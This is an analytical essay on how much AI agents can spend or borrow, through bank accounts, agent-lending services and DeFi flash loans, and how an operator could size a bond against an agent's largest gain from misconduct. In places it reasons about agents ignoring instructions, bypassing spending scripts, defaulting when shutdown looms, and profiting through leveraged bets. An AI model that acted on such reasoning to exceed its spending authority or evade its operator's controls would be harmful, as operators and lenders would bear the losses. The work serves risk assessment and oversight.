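The consumer agents now reaching a mass market spend through accounts like these. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, can buy things through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. OpenAI's Dots buy things through whatever accounts their user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month.

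Neither agent needs credit of its own. Each can spend the user's money through a connected bank account, or the card issuer's money through a connected credit card. A user with a $20 subscription and $10,000 of unused credit may give an agent access to far more money than most of the crypto agents described earlier hold. The lender doesn't have to assess the agent because it has already assessed the user.

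The number of users creates another risk. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). If a faulty update made every account overspend by $10, users would face more than $100 million in unwanted charges, though no single account would look alarming.

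### How much could an agent spend before someone stops it?

An operator can make a rough estimate from three numbers for each account: the spending limit L, the rate r at which the agent can spend, and the time t until somebody notices a problem and cuts off access. The exposure on one account is whichever is smaller, the limit or the rate multiplied by the time. The total is the sum over all accounts:

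exposure = min(L₁, r₁ × t₁) + min(L₂, r₂ × t₂) + …

Suppose an agent has three accounts and can spend $200 an hour through each, and its operator would take 12 hours to stop it.

| Account | Limit | $200 an hour for 12 hours | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company credit card | $5,000 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Token for one online shop | $500 | $2,400 | $500 |
| Stablecoin wallet | $500 | $2,400 | $500 |
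| Total | $6,000 | | $3,400 |

Faster detection reduces only the exposure on the card. If the operator noticed after six hours, that exposure would halve to $1,200 and the total would fall to $2,200. The two small accounts would still add $500 each, because the agent could empty either in two and a half hours.

The spending rate is the least reliable number here. Past behaviour doesn't show how fast an agent could spend, since one that usually spends $200 an hour can place a $5,000 order in a second if nothing prevents it. Unless the bank or wallet enforces an hourly cap, it is safer to assume that the agent could reach every limit before anyone reacts, which makes the exposure $6,000. If the $200 is an enforced cap on the agent's combined hourly spending, the exposure is only $2,400.

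An account's stated limit can also differ from the amount an agent could end up owing. If the shop token's $500 allowance renews at midnight, a 12-hour problem that runs past midnight exposes $1,000 on that account. If several virtual cards draw on a single credit line, the line's unused balance caps their combined exposure. Some post-paid accounts have no firm limit. At $200 an hour, a cloud-computing account billed monthly could run up $12,000 over a 60-hour weekend, and its owner might not find out until the bill arrives at the end of the month.

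The result estimates what the operator could lose or owe, which differs from the largest gain (G). If the agent wastes $3,400 on unwanted software, the operator bears the loss and the agent gains nothing. But if the agent buys something it can resell or use for its own ends, much of the $3,400 could count towards G. Of the $3,400 in the example, $2,400 is borrowed, and an estimate based on the wallet alone would miss both the card and the token.

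### The terms that institutions are setting

Ant International's account for agents, introduced in September 2026, has the most generous terms so far. Ant promises to cover losses when an agent is tricked or makes a mistake, and says no other payments firm matches this promise, PYMNTS reports. It is less clear what happens when an agent understands its instructions and ignores them, which is neither a trick nor a mistake but is the behavior a bond would have to deter. Ant's payment protocol also lets agents pay each other as little as $0.000001.

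The same month, Ant began work with Visa and Mastercard on a shared way to identify agents, according to TechNode's *Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments* (2026). If the work succeeds, one payment company could recognise an agent that another had checked.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has focused on checks made just before a payment. On 3 July it published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, developed with eight companies, including Ant, Visa, Mastercard and JPMorganChase. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) describes a system that confirms an agent's identity and permissions, looks up the rules for that agent, checks every payment or trade against them before it goes through, and logs the result. The system can approve a payment, approve it but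 flag it for review, hold it for a person's approval, or refuse it. For example, a bank might approve a $20 order automatically and hold a $2,000 one.

In the exposure estimate, such a check enforces L and r, whereas monitoring after the fact can only shorten t. The check is probably more useful, since software can spend very quickly. The check is also voluntary. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS told Singapore's parliament in August that its broader guidelines on AI risk do cover agents, but it was still finalising them.

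Large American banks have refused to let AI agents access accounts, though two of them left room to change their October bans later. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America intends to keep its restriction until it settles who is liable for AI-authorised payments, and that it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorganChase is building its own protective tools first, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has warned of thousands of "rogue agents".

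The banks also have a commercial motive for the restrictions. Agents could move idle cash out of checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average in the United States, into products that pay 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorganChase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined profits. The worry about liability is real, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. But a bank concerned only with theft and error could allow small payments to approved sellers, while a complete ban on transactions also prevents agents from moving deposits elsewhere.

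Enforcing the ban is difficult because an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks much like the customer. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* relays an Axios report that banks have found agents inside customer accounts, some of them attempting transactions, and that several banks are changing their terms of service. Bank of America has told customers to stop giving agents their passwords (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*). A password carries no limit of its own, so an agent that has one can move whatever the customer could, including any overdraft or credit line that the customer can draw on online.

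*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that by November, major banks were warning customers that they could be financially responsible for an agent's mistakes. The American banks refuse agents access and warn that customers who let an agent in anyway may bear the loss, whereas Ant accepts agents and covers much of the loss.

### An account of its own, or permission to spend the operator's money

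Companies that run agents can either give each agent its own funded account or leave the money where it is and give the agent limited authority to spend it.

If an agent has a separate account that holds $5,000, with no overdraft or card attached, it can spend at most $5,000 even if every other control fails. The agent's transactions don't mix with anyone else's, so an auditor can follow them easily, and the operator can freeze the account without disrupting the rest of the business. A provider that knows the account belongs to an agent can also monitor it accordingly, which is part of what Ant offers.

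The drawback is that most of the money sits idle. A company with 1,000 agents and $5,000 in each account would have $5 million scattered among them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents may not need to hold money, only to have permission to spend it. The company's treasury would keep the cash together and authorize the software to make approved payments. For each payment, a control system would identify the agent, decide how much it may spend, with whom and for what, and then choose whether to pay by virtual card, stablecoin or bank transfer.

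This is cheaper and more flexible, and it lets the company refuse an unsuitable purchase that an agent with its own funded account could make. But the spending limit is now a software rule instead of an account balance. If someone sets the limit wrongly or the control system fails, the agent may be able to draw on the company's main account or its full credit line. The company might also let a thousand agents spend $5,000 each but set aside only $500,000, reasonably expecting that few will spend at once. A fault that affected all of them could then commit it to $5 million.

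Letting an agent spend the operator's funds directly suits companies that want tight control over what it buys and can enforce limits the agent can't change. A separate prepaid account is safer where those controls are new or untested, and because it provides no credit, it makes the agent's borrowing power easy to estimate. Many operators will probably combine the two by putting a modest sum in a separate account and requiring approval for anything larger. This caps the agent's spending only if it has no other card, login or wallet.

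## Credit lines backed by a person or company: Aave delegation, ClawCredit and Bank of Bots

An agent with no money of its own can't borrow from Aave or open a futures position, because both require a deposit. Since early 2026, a few developers and young companies have offered such agents credit anyway. When an offer makes clear who repays, that party is usually a person or company, and the agent only decides when to borrow and what to buy.

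### Borrowing against somebody else's collateral

Aave lets a user who has pledged collateral authorise another address to borrow against it, which is called credit delegation. Agent Credit, a free set of scripts, lets an AI agent borrow this way. Product Hunt's *Agent Credit* (2026) dates its launch to 9 February and describes it as the first credit line for agents. The scripts work with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal AI agents, and with most other agent software.

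ClawHub's *Agent Credit*, the page where OpenClaw users install the scripts, gives an example. A person (the delegator) deposits $10,000 of crypto in Aave. At a loan-to-value ratio of 80%, this supports $8,000 of debt. The delegator sets a separate cap for each asset the agent may borrow, such as 500 USDC and 0.1 ether. The agent has its own wallet and key, and never sees the delegator's key. When it borrows 100 USDC, the money arrives in its wallet, and Aave records the debt against the delegator. The agent can repay from its wallet. Suggested uses include paying network fees and buying $100 of ether every week.

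If the agent borrows the full 500 USDC and loses it on a bad trade, the delegator owes 500 USDC plus interest. If nobody repays and the collateral loses value, a liquidator can take the delegator's crypto, as with any Aave loan. Aave's lenders are no worse off than if the delegator had borrowed the money, but the delegator has in effect made an unsecured loan to the agent. Setting the cap to zero stops further borrowing at once, as ustack.app's *Agent Credit* explains, but the existing debt remains.

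An agent that borrows against a delegator's crypto loses nothing if it doesn't repay, whereas one that borrows against its own crypto loses collateral worth more than the loan. An agent with a delegated credit cap of 500 USDC can therefore spend $500, and the most it can gain by keeping the money (G) is also $500.

By default, the scripts are meant to refuse any loan above 1,000 USDC and any loan that would leave the delegator's health factor below 1.5. However, an automated code review, ClawHub's *Agent Credit* (2026), found in May that neither check fully worked. The cap applied only to loans in USDC, and the scripts checked the health factor before the loan instead of calculating what it would be afterwards.

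This gap could cost the delegator money. A delegator with $10,000 of collateral, a liquidation threshold of 83% and $5,500 of existing debt has a health factor of 8,300 ÷ 5,500, or about 1.51, which passes the check. If the agent then borrows $2,500 of ether, the debt rises to $8,000 and the health factor falls to about 1.04, close to liquidation.

An agent that holds its own key can bypass even a perfect script by sending a transaction directly to Aave. The limits that matter are the delegator's caps, which Aave's contracts enforce. A security note on the installation page suggests starting with $50 to $100. The page shows about 1,400 downloads but gives no figures for borrowing.

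### ClawCredit: credit for purchases

ClawCredit, from the San Francisco startup t54 Labs, requires no collateral and bases its lending decision on the agent itself. According to ClawHub's *Claw Credit by t54*, an agent needs an invitation code to apply and must submit the program code for its main decisions, its standing instructions and transcripts of its recent work. t54's risk engine, Trustline, then sets a credit limit in dollars. Trustline may revise the limit daily or at any time, based on how much the agent reveals and whether it has repaid on time, according to Pkg Stats' *@t54-labs/clawcredit-sdk*.

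To buy something, the agent sends ClawCredit the seller's address, the price and a record of the reasoning behind the purchase. If ClawCredit approves, it pays the seller in stablecoins through x402 and passes the seller's response to the agent. Feedbagel's *ClawCredit Offers Autonomous Credit Lines for AI Agents* lists the permitted uses as computing time, x402 services and goods sold through x402.

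With ClawCredit, the agent never receives cash, so it can't use the credit as margin on a futures exchange or send it to another wallet. That makes ClawCredit safer for the lender than Aave delegation, where the agent receives tokens it can spend anywhere. But the agent might still resell what it buys, or use computing time bought on credit for its own purposes. The restriction also depends on ClawCredit recognising sellers that are secretly working with the borrower.

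For now, a person has to repay, and the guide tells agents not to attempt it. The agent checks the balance regularly and reminds its user when payment is due within three days. The user pays from a wallet through ClawCredit's website. The guide does not explain what happens if the user refuses. It also gives no typical credit limit, interest rate or default rate, and mentions no identity check apart from the invitation code. A separate review, ClawHub's *Claw Credit by t54* (2026), warns that the user could be left responsible for the debt. It found no documented spending caps or requirement to approve each purchase.

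t54 does report a large number of payments, but they are not loans. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a copy of a post by Amazon and t54 staff, reports more than 20 million transactions through x402-secure, a t54 product that checks whether a seller is safe to pay. Each was worth between a tenth of a cent and one cent, so 20 million of them add up to somewhere between $20,000 and $200,000. The post describes ClawCredit only as a source of funds that an agent can use within a spending limit set in Amazon's system. That limit is useful because the agent can't raise it or start a new session to get around it.

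It isn't clear how well ClawCredit can predict repayment. A record of an agent's reasoning could reveal a fault, such as buying the same data repeatedly, but it is much weaker evidence of an intention to default, because the agent writes the reasoning itself. The code may not help much either, because most of an agent's behaviour comes from its language model and instructions, and an operator can change both after ClawCredit has approved the loan.

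The business is also very young. The Block's *Ripple, Franklin Templeton join $5 million seed round* (2026) reported in February that t54 had 12 employees and planned to offer credit lines. In October, t54 Labs' *t54 Expands AI Agent Finance Partnerships with Three MOUs* (2026) announced preliminary agreements with three financial firms to explore ways to verify an agent's identity and its authority to make a transaction.

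### bond.credit: investors insure the loan

bond.credit plans to have investors absorb the losses. Circle's *bond.credit*, a directory entry written by the company, describes credit lines that agents can use to trade, manage funds or pay operating costs. The size of a line depends on a trust score. Other people stake crypto to insure the loans and presumably earn a fee for doing so. If an agent performs badly, they can lose their stake.

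The entry gives no figures for credit limits, loan volumes or defaults, and does not mention an identity check. Circle says it makes no claim about the accuracy of such entries, so the only support for this one is bond.credit's own account.

Insurance of this kind covers losses only up to the amount staked. A proposed lending system for the XRP Ledger, a blockchain on which t54 also operates, has a similar safeguard. XRP Ledger Standards describes an optional rule under which the firm arranging the loans deposits a percentage of the total debt, and part of the deposit goes to the lenders after a default. If a firm has arranged $1 million of loans and deposited 10%, the lenders can recover at most $100,000 from the deposit. That would easily cover one small borrower's default, but agents often share the same underlying model, and a fault in it could make many of them lose money in the same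 week.

bond.credit also wants to issue a stablecoin, agUSD, backed partly by how well the agents perform. Holders of agUSD would then have a stake in the agents' trading without choosing to lend to any of them.

### Bank of Bots and the "first loan" to an agent

In April 2026 Bank of Bots announced what it called the world's first loan to an AI agent. According to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received USDC in a wallet it controlled. Nobody had to approve the final steps, but the agent's human operator had passed an identity check beforehand.

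Bank of Bots rates agents with a BOB Score, which takes into account how much they pay, how many parties they deal with, how old their accounts are and whether they have repaid past debts. ClawHub's *Bank of Bots* likens it to FICO, the main US consumer credit score. Agents build the score by submitting proof of their payments. But the company says only that the loan was based partly on the agent's record, so the operator's finances may have mattered more.

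The announcement gives no loan amount, interest rate or due date, and doesn't explain who must pay if the agent can't. An identified operator is liable only if it guaranteed the loan or a court treats the agent's signature as the operator's. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots emerges from stealth with financial infrastructure for AI agents* repeats the company's argument that an agent without capital stops working when its wallet is empty, but a credit line only postpones this until the agent reaches its borrowing limit.

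Whether the claim to be first is true depends on the definition. Agent Credit had made almost the same claim two months earlier, and any program with a key and some crypto could already borrow from Aave. An agent signing a loan agreement and receiving money without pledging collateral seems new, if that is what happened, but the announcement doesn't mention collateral.

| | What the agent receives | Who bears the loss if it does not repay | Identity check | Published figures |
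|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Credit | Tokens it can send anywhere | The person who pledged the collateral | None | About 1,400 downloads |
| ClawCredit | Purchases from sellers that accept x402 | Its user if the user pays, otherwise ClawCredit | None described beyond an invitation code | None on loans |
| bond.credit | Capital for trading and operating costs | People who stake crypto as insurance, then the lenders | None described | None |
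| Bank of Bots | USDC in its own wallet | Not stated | Yes, of the operator | One loan of undisclosed size |

### Ordinary business credit

These products are probably tiny compared with the credit that companies already have and can let an agent use. A company may have cards, monthly billing for cloud computing or AI models, a bank loan, and suppliers who allow 30 days to pay. Lenders look at the company's sales and assets, and often ask the owner of a small company for a personal guarantee.

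Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is an example. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened it in 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna chooses what to sell and buys it with a company card. But Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the staff. It owes the card company for whatever Luna buys, and if the shop fails, the landlord will still expect Andon Labs to pay the rent.

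The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its authority. American law on electronic signatures accepts contracts made by software if the software's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound, so the parties could dispute whether a particular purchase was attributable to the company. A Canadian case from 2024 suggests that companies will struggle to deny responsibility for their software. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and made Air Canada pay. But that was a small claim about bad advice, and a court might treat an unauthorised $500,000 loan differently. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that American lawmakers took up the issue of agents that move money in early September 2026.

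An operator that owes a debt may also be unable to pay it. If a company with $1,000 in assets lets its agent run up $20,000 in bills, limited liability protects the owner, and the suppliers may recover very little unless the owner gave a personal guarantee. A lender that checks only that the company exists learns little about whether it can pay.

The type of credit determines how much an agent can do with it. A working-capital loan, meant for everyday costs such as wages and stock, puts cash in the company's bank account, where an agent with access could spend it on almost anything. Suppliers that give credit provide goods, which the agent would have to resell to get cash. With an equipment loan, the lender typically pays the seller directly and can repossess the equipment after a default.

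USD.AI, a crypto lending platform, makes equipment loans to companies that operate the computing hardware used to run AI models, with the hardware as collateral. An agent running on that hardware is not the borrower and usually has no power to sell it.

An operator estimating the credit available to an agent (B) should therefore count only the credit the agent can access. Suppose a company has a card with $20,000 available, suppliers who will deliver $30,000 of stock before payment, and an unused $100,000 bank loan. If the agent can use the card and order stock but cannot draw on the loan, its B is $50,000. If it also has the login for the bank account and can draw on the loan, its B is $150,000.

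### When a borrower nobody can find has reason to repay

A lender with no collateral, no guarantor and no one to sue can still threaten to stop lending. Whether that threat is enough to make the borrower repay depends on how much the borrower values future loans.

Let v be the value to the agent of having access to credit for one period, after interest. Let δ be the value today of a dollar received one period later. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next month is worth 90 cents now. An agent that defaults keeps the money it owes but loses the benefit of all later loans. Repaying is therefore the better choice as long as

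debt ≤ δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv ÷ (1 − δ)

With v = $100 and δ = 0.9, the limit is $900. At any larger debt, a purely self-interested agent would keep the money.

The limit falls sharply if a defaulter can return. If the agent is shut out for only two periods, default costs it $90 + $81, or $171. If it is shut out for n periods, the limit is δv(1 − δⁿ) ÷ (1 − δ).

| Periods without credit after a default | Largest debt the agent has reason to repay |
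|---|---|
| 1 | $90 |
| 2 | $171 |
| 5 | $369 |
| 10 | $586 |
| Permanent exclusion | $900 |

The discount factor δ must also include the chance that the agent will still be running. If its operator has a 50% chance of replacing it each period, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and even the threat of permanent exclusion supports only about $82 of debt. If the agent knows it will be shut down before the next period, it has no selfish reason to repay.

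Competition between lenders can also weaken the threat of losing access to credit. If an agent can default on one lender and get the same terms from another, losing access to the first barely matters. Lenders can prevent this by sharing records of defaults, if they can recognise the borrower.

*Towards anonymous undercollateralized loans* (Dong, 2023) develops this idea for DeFi. In Dong's model, an anonymous borrower has to take ordinary overcollateralised loans for several years before qualifying for one with less collateral, which the lender can't liquidate early. A borrower that defaults has to start again, and opening a new address doesn't help because every new address has the same waiting period.

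The interest rate on the better loan must be higher than the rate on an ordinary loan, or nobody would offer it, but low enough that the borrower prefers repaying to defaulting. Dong's main example assumes a three-year wait and a 2% rate on ordinary loans. Dong finds a maximum rate of about 10.8%, using American stock returns from 1925 to 2023 to represent the collateral. A longer wait raises the maximum, but the effect is minimal beyond ten years.

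These loans still require substantial collateral. In the example, the borrower pledges $10,000 of collateral for a $10,000 loan, while an ordinary loan would require $20,000. The borrower gains by defaulting only if the collateral is worth less than the debt when the loan is due.

Even then, 10.8% is not a safe maximum. Dong compares a borrower who always repays with one who defaults whenever the collateral is worth less than the debt, but leaves out a borrower who defaults only after a large fall in the collateral's value. The better loan is worth about $520 a year to the borrower at 10.8%, according to Dong's formulas, so losing it for three years costs about $1,500. If the collateral has fallen by half, the borrower can avoid an $11,080 debt by giving up $5,000 of collateral, a gain of $6,080, so the threat of exclusion would fail in a crash.

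The $520 is also too high. The better loan frees $10,000 of collateral, which the borrower can lend out for about $220 a year, but it costs $880 more in interest than an ordinary loan. The better loan is worth more in the model only because Dong counts the pledged collateral's average price rise as a benefit of that loan but not of the ordinary one, even though the borrower owns the collateral in both cases. Some borrowers might still pay extra to avoid early liquidation, but probably not that much. Dong makes a reasonable case that exclusion can encourage repayment, but the figure for how much interest a lender could charge is unreliable.

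### Reputation as a substitute for collateral

Xu argues that agents which start with no assets could never borrow under ordinary lending rules, and proposes "reputation capital" as an alternative. An agent would earn a public score by completing tasks well, on time and within the rules. It would put that score at risk when it borrows, so a default would reduce its chances of getting later work and loans. Xu wants a separate score for each type of task, since an agent that reviews code well may be poor at other tasks.

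An agent may make thousands of small payments in a week, so a lender could gather evidence about it much faster than about a person who repays a mortgage once a month. If the payments are on a blockchain, the lender can check them without relying on what the agent reports. Reputation also supports some trade that no court protects. Dong points to illegal online markets, where buyers often send money to anonymous sellers who value their reviews. However, some of those sellers disappear with the money, and a seller with excellent reviews can take the most.

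Several small projects already lend on this basis. Moloc lets an agent borrow $10 without a deposit at first, $50 after 50 repayments and $750 after 500. The tiers depend on the number of repayments, not their size. If an agent could borrow and repay a trivial sum for 5 cents in fees, it could reach the $750 limit for $25. Another risk is that one operator could open a thousand accounts and borrow $10,000 in total, unless Moloc limits the number of accounts per operator.

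Moloc lends more cautiously to agents that make a deposit. It limits their borrowing to a share of the deposit, which starts at 50% and approaches 100% as the agent repays more loans. An agent with a long, perfect record and a $1,000 deposit can therefore borrow almost $1,000, which is no more than it could have spent by keeping the deposit.

Clawrence, a project described on Karma HQ, also raises its limits gradually. An agent with a low score can't borrow, one with a medium score can borrow 65% of its collateral's value, and one with a very high score can borrow 100%. The highest tier requires at least five completed loans and 30 days of history. Its loan-to-collateral ratio is the same as in Dong's example, but an agent can reach it in a month instead of three years. A borrower who defaults could requalify much sooner, so the threat of exclusion is far weaker.

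The main objection to reputation is that agents are easy to copy and rename. A person who defaults can't easily become someone else, but an agent's reputation belongs to a key or an account, and its operator can start an identical copy under a new one. The copy loses the old score but keeps the skills that earned it. If building a new score takes two periods, default costs the agent only the $171 from the earlier example. If the operator built a second score in advance, default may cost almost nothing.

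Conversely, a good score can end up attached to a different agent. An operator can sell a key with an excellent record, or replace the model behind it with a cheaper one. The lender would still see hundreds of repayments, but they would be weak evidence of whether the agent now asking for money will repay.

Borrowers can also build a false record by lending to themselves. Dong suggests that a lender count only the loans it made itself. That would prevent this, but an honest agent would have to build a new record with each lender, and an agent that defaulted on one lender would keep a clean record with the others.

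A lender can make a new identity hard to establish, for example by requiring years of borrowing or a large fee, but this also keeps out honest newcomers. The developers of FiborAccounts, an agent-banking project on a test network, asked on Product Hunt whether to exclude an agent permanently after its first default or to lower its score. Permanent exclusion is the better deterrent in theory, but it does little if the agent can return under another name. For now, a human guardian controls each agent's account in their system, so the lender can exclude the guardian, who is harder to replace than a key.

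The simplest solution is to connect the score to a verified person or company, which may be why Bank of Bots checked the operator. One agent's default can then count against the operator's other agents, and the operator can't escape the default by deleting the agent. But if the lender feels safe because of this link, the credit depends much more on the operator than on the agent's record.

A bond can cover the part of a debt that reputation does not. If an agent owes $1,200 and would lose $900 of future benefits by defaulting, a $300 bond removes its reason to default. If the agent could return after two periods, the bond would have to be $1,029. If it could return immediately under a new name, the bond would have to be the full $1,200, making the loan fully collateralised.

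## Calculating the largest gain with and without borrowing

Anyone who sizes a bond needs to know how the largest gain (G) changes with the capital an agent can use. A closely related quantity in DeFi research is maximal extractable value (MEV), the most that somebody can take out of smart contracts by choosing which transactions to make and in what order. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2026) defines one version of MEV for an adversary with limited wealth and another for one with unlimited wealth. The difference is the most that extra capital, borrowed or not, could add to the adversary's gain.

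### Limited and unlimited wealth

The framework starts with a set of contracts that might be victims, C, and an adversary with wealth W. It holds the price of every token fixed and considers every sequence of transactions that the adversary could make. The limited-wealth measure is the largest loss that any of these sequences causes:

MEV(W) = the largest fall in the value that C holds, over all sequences open to an adversary with wealth W

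The unlimited-wealth measure is the highest level that this loss reaches for any amount of wealth:

MEV∞ = the maximum of MEV(W) over all W

Bartoletti and colleagues prove that more wealth never lowers the loss. In symbols, if W ≤ W′, then MEV(W) ≤ MEV(W′), where W ≤ W′ means the richer adversary has at least as much of every token. Contracts in the model have no access to a user's balance, so a rich adversary can copy a poor one's transactions and leave its extra money unused. Bartoletti and Zunino (2023), in *A theoretical basis for MEV*, point out that the result would fail for a contract that pays out only when users hold some exact number of tokens, but most real contracts don't depend on money outside their control.

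They also prove that the loss stops rising beyond some level of wealth, and that it never exceeds what the contracts hold. There is a W* such that MEV(W) = MEV∞ for every W ≥ W*, and

0 ≤ MEV(W) ≤ MEV∞ ≤ value that C holds

The ceiling helps explain why the loss levels off. Tokens come in indivisible units, so the loss can take only a finite number of values between zero and the ceiling. A loss that never falls as wealth grows can therefore increase only a finite number of times.

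A small increase in an adversary's capital can greatly increase the largest gain. In one of the paper's examples, a contract holds 100 ether and releases it only after somebody has paid a fee of one token to another contract. An adversary with that token can take all the ether, but somebody who tested the contract with an empty wallet could take nothing and would think it was safe.

MEV(W) measures the victims' loss, while G is the agent's gain. The framework counts all the money that leaves the victims, wherever it goes, because Bartoletti and colleagues also want to protect contracts from attackers who don't care about profit. In another example, every token is worth $1 and an adversary with three of them trades through two exchange pools. The second pool loses $1, the first gains $1, and the adversary ends with the $3 it started with. If C includes every contract on the blockchain, the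 total loss is at least as large as the adversary's gain, because the adversary can't take money directly from other users' wallets. MEV is then a safe upper estimate of what an agent could gain on that blockchain at fixed prices, though it may be much too high.

### Why flash loans justify the unlimited case, and when they don't

A flash loan lets a poor agent act as if it had unlimited wealth for one transaction. An earlier version of the framework, *DeFi composability as MEV non-interference* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2023), calls an adversary with unlimited capital "quite realistic" for this reason. The survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also concludes that flash loans remove the capital barrier. The lenders' pools are finite, but they only have to cover the gap between W and W*. At bZx in 2020, the most profitable trades needed far less money than the traders had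 borrowed.

This argument covers attacks that fit into one transaction, whereas the definition of MEV allows any sequence of transactions. The difference often doesn't matter, because an agent can write a contract that carries out the whole sequence in one transaction. But this doesn't work if a step involves waiting or if the sequence needs more computation than a block can hold.

*A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) describes attacks that require only that the adversary have enough of a certain token. In one, the adversary changes how much of a lending pool is in use and profits from the effect on interest. If the interest builds up over time, the money has to stay in place meanwhile, so a flash loan can't fund the attack and the agent would need its own capital or an ordinary loan.

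Bartoletti and Zunino's theory excludes attacks that take several blocks. Over a longer period, prices move, honest users respond and some outcomes depend on chance. Assuming the best possible future for the adversary would give it impossible luck. For example, it would always guess correctly whether a secret number is odd or even. An estimate of G for a slow attack therefore has to use the capital that the agent can keep throughout the attack and a forecast of what everyone else will do.

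### A harmless arbitrage

Arbitrage is a convenient example because G has an exact formula. Bartoletti and Zunino treat this kind of gain as legitimate because arbitrage brings a pool's price back into line with the rest of the market.

Suppose an exchange pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and the product of the two amounts always stays at 100 million. The pool's price is $100 per token, while the same token sells for $121 elsewhere. An agent can buy from the pool and sell elsewhere, but each purchase raises the pool's price.

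If the agent pays in $1,000, the pool has $101,000 and keeps 100,000,000 ÷ 101,000, or about 990.1 tokens. The agent receives the other 9.9 tokens and sells them for $1,198, a gain of $198. Ignoring trading fees, an agent that spends d dollars gains

121,000 × d ÷ (100,000 + d) − d

The gain is largest when d is $10,000, which raises the pool's price to $121 and makes the agent $1,000. An agent that spent $20,000 would make only $167, because it would pay up to $144 for tokens worth $121. But an agent that has $20,000 can leave half of it unspent, so its G is still $1,000.

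A flash loan can supply the part of the $10,000 that an agent lacks. At a fee of 0.05%, an agent with $1,000 would pay $4.50 to borrow the other $9,000 and would keep about $995.

| Own capital | G from one purchase without borrowing | G with a flash loan at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $995 |
| $1,000 | $198 | $995 |
| $5,000 | $762 | $997 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

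In the framework's terms, W* is $10,000 and MEV∞ is $1,000. The pool's holdings, valued at the outside price, fall from $221,000 to $220,000, so in this case the victim's loss equals the agent's gain. The ceiling is the full $221,000, which is correct but far too high to help size a bond.

The $198 gain is for an agent that buys only once. If the agent could sell its tokens and use the proceeds to buy more from the pool before anyone else traded, it would earn the full $1,000 in seven rounds without borrowing. If both markets were on the same blockchain, a contract could run all seven rounds in one transaction. If they weren't, a flash loan wouldn't help either, because the agent couldn't sell the tokens in time to repay it. The agent's own capital therefore matters less for this arbitrage than the table suggests, unless something prevents the agent from repeating the trade.

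Capital matters more when the agent needs a large sum all at once. Bartoletti and colleagues analyse a bet that pays a fixed amount if a token's price in an exchange pool at least doubles. The pool holds 600 ether and 600 tokens. Ignoring fees, it takes about 249 ether to double the price. An agent with 200 ether can't win the bet this way, even by repeating a smaller trade. An agent with 249 ether wins the whole payoff and can then reverse its trade to get its ether back. It needs the ether only for a moment, so a flash loan would be enough.

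### What each kind of credit adds

The other channels affect G differently. The table applies each of them to an agent with $1,000, using the arbitrage where it fits.

| Channel | Effect on G | Example for an agent with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash loan | Removes the capital limit for one transaction | The arbitrage earns about $995 instead of $198 |
| Perpetual futures, looped loans | Multiply exposure to a price but add no cash | With a tenfold short position, a 20% price fall earns $2,000 instead of $200 |
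| Loan against the agent's own collateral | Adds spendable money up to a limit, but less than the collateral would sell for | The agent pledges $1,000 of ether, borrows $750 and earns $151 from the arbitrage |
| Cards, monthly bills, purchase credit | Add spendable money up to a limit, often only with certain sellers | A $500 limit pays for $500 of goods, which may have some resale value |
| Cash credit that someone else secures | Adds spendable money and, if the agent doesn't repay, the unpaid debt itself | $500 of delegated credit raises the gain to $788 |

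The $788 in the last row is $288 from arbitrage plus the $500 loan, if the agent doesn't repay it. Borrowing the $500 lets the agent spend $1,500 in the pool to earn the $288. If it keeps the $500, the person who pledged the collateral owes the debt. The pool limits what the agent can earn from arbitrage, but the gain from not repaying grows by a dollar for every dollar of credit.

Adding up the rows can overstate total G, because the agent can't use the same dollar twice. If it puts its $1,000 down as margin for a short position, it has nothing left to spend in the pool. But a flash loan frees the agent's capital for other bets, because the agent could carry out the arbitrage with borrowed money and use all of its own as margin.

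### A bet placed somewhere else

An agent with a position on another venue can gain more than the victim holds. In the example of the bet on a pool's price, the pool ends up with what it had at the start, and the agent's gain comes entirely from whoever sold the bet. An analyst who looked only at the pool would put the largest loss at zero. The analyst could correct this by adding the bet's contract to the set of victims, but only if they knew about the bet.

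Leverage makes the difference larger. In the earlier example of a tenfold short position, an agent with $10,000 of margin earned $20,000 when its misconduct cut the price of a project's token by 20%. Suppose the misconduct also lets the agent take all $15,000 that the project's contract holds:

total gain = $15,000 + 20% × $100,000 = $35,000

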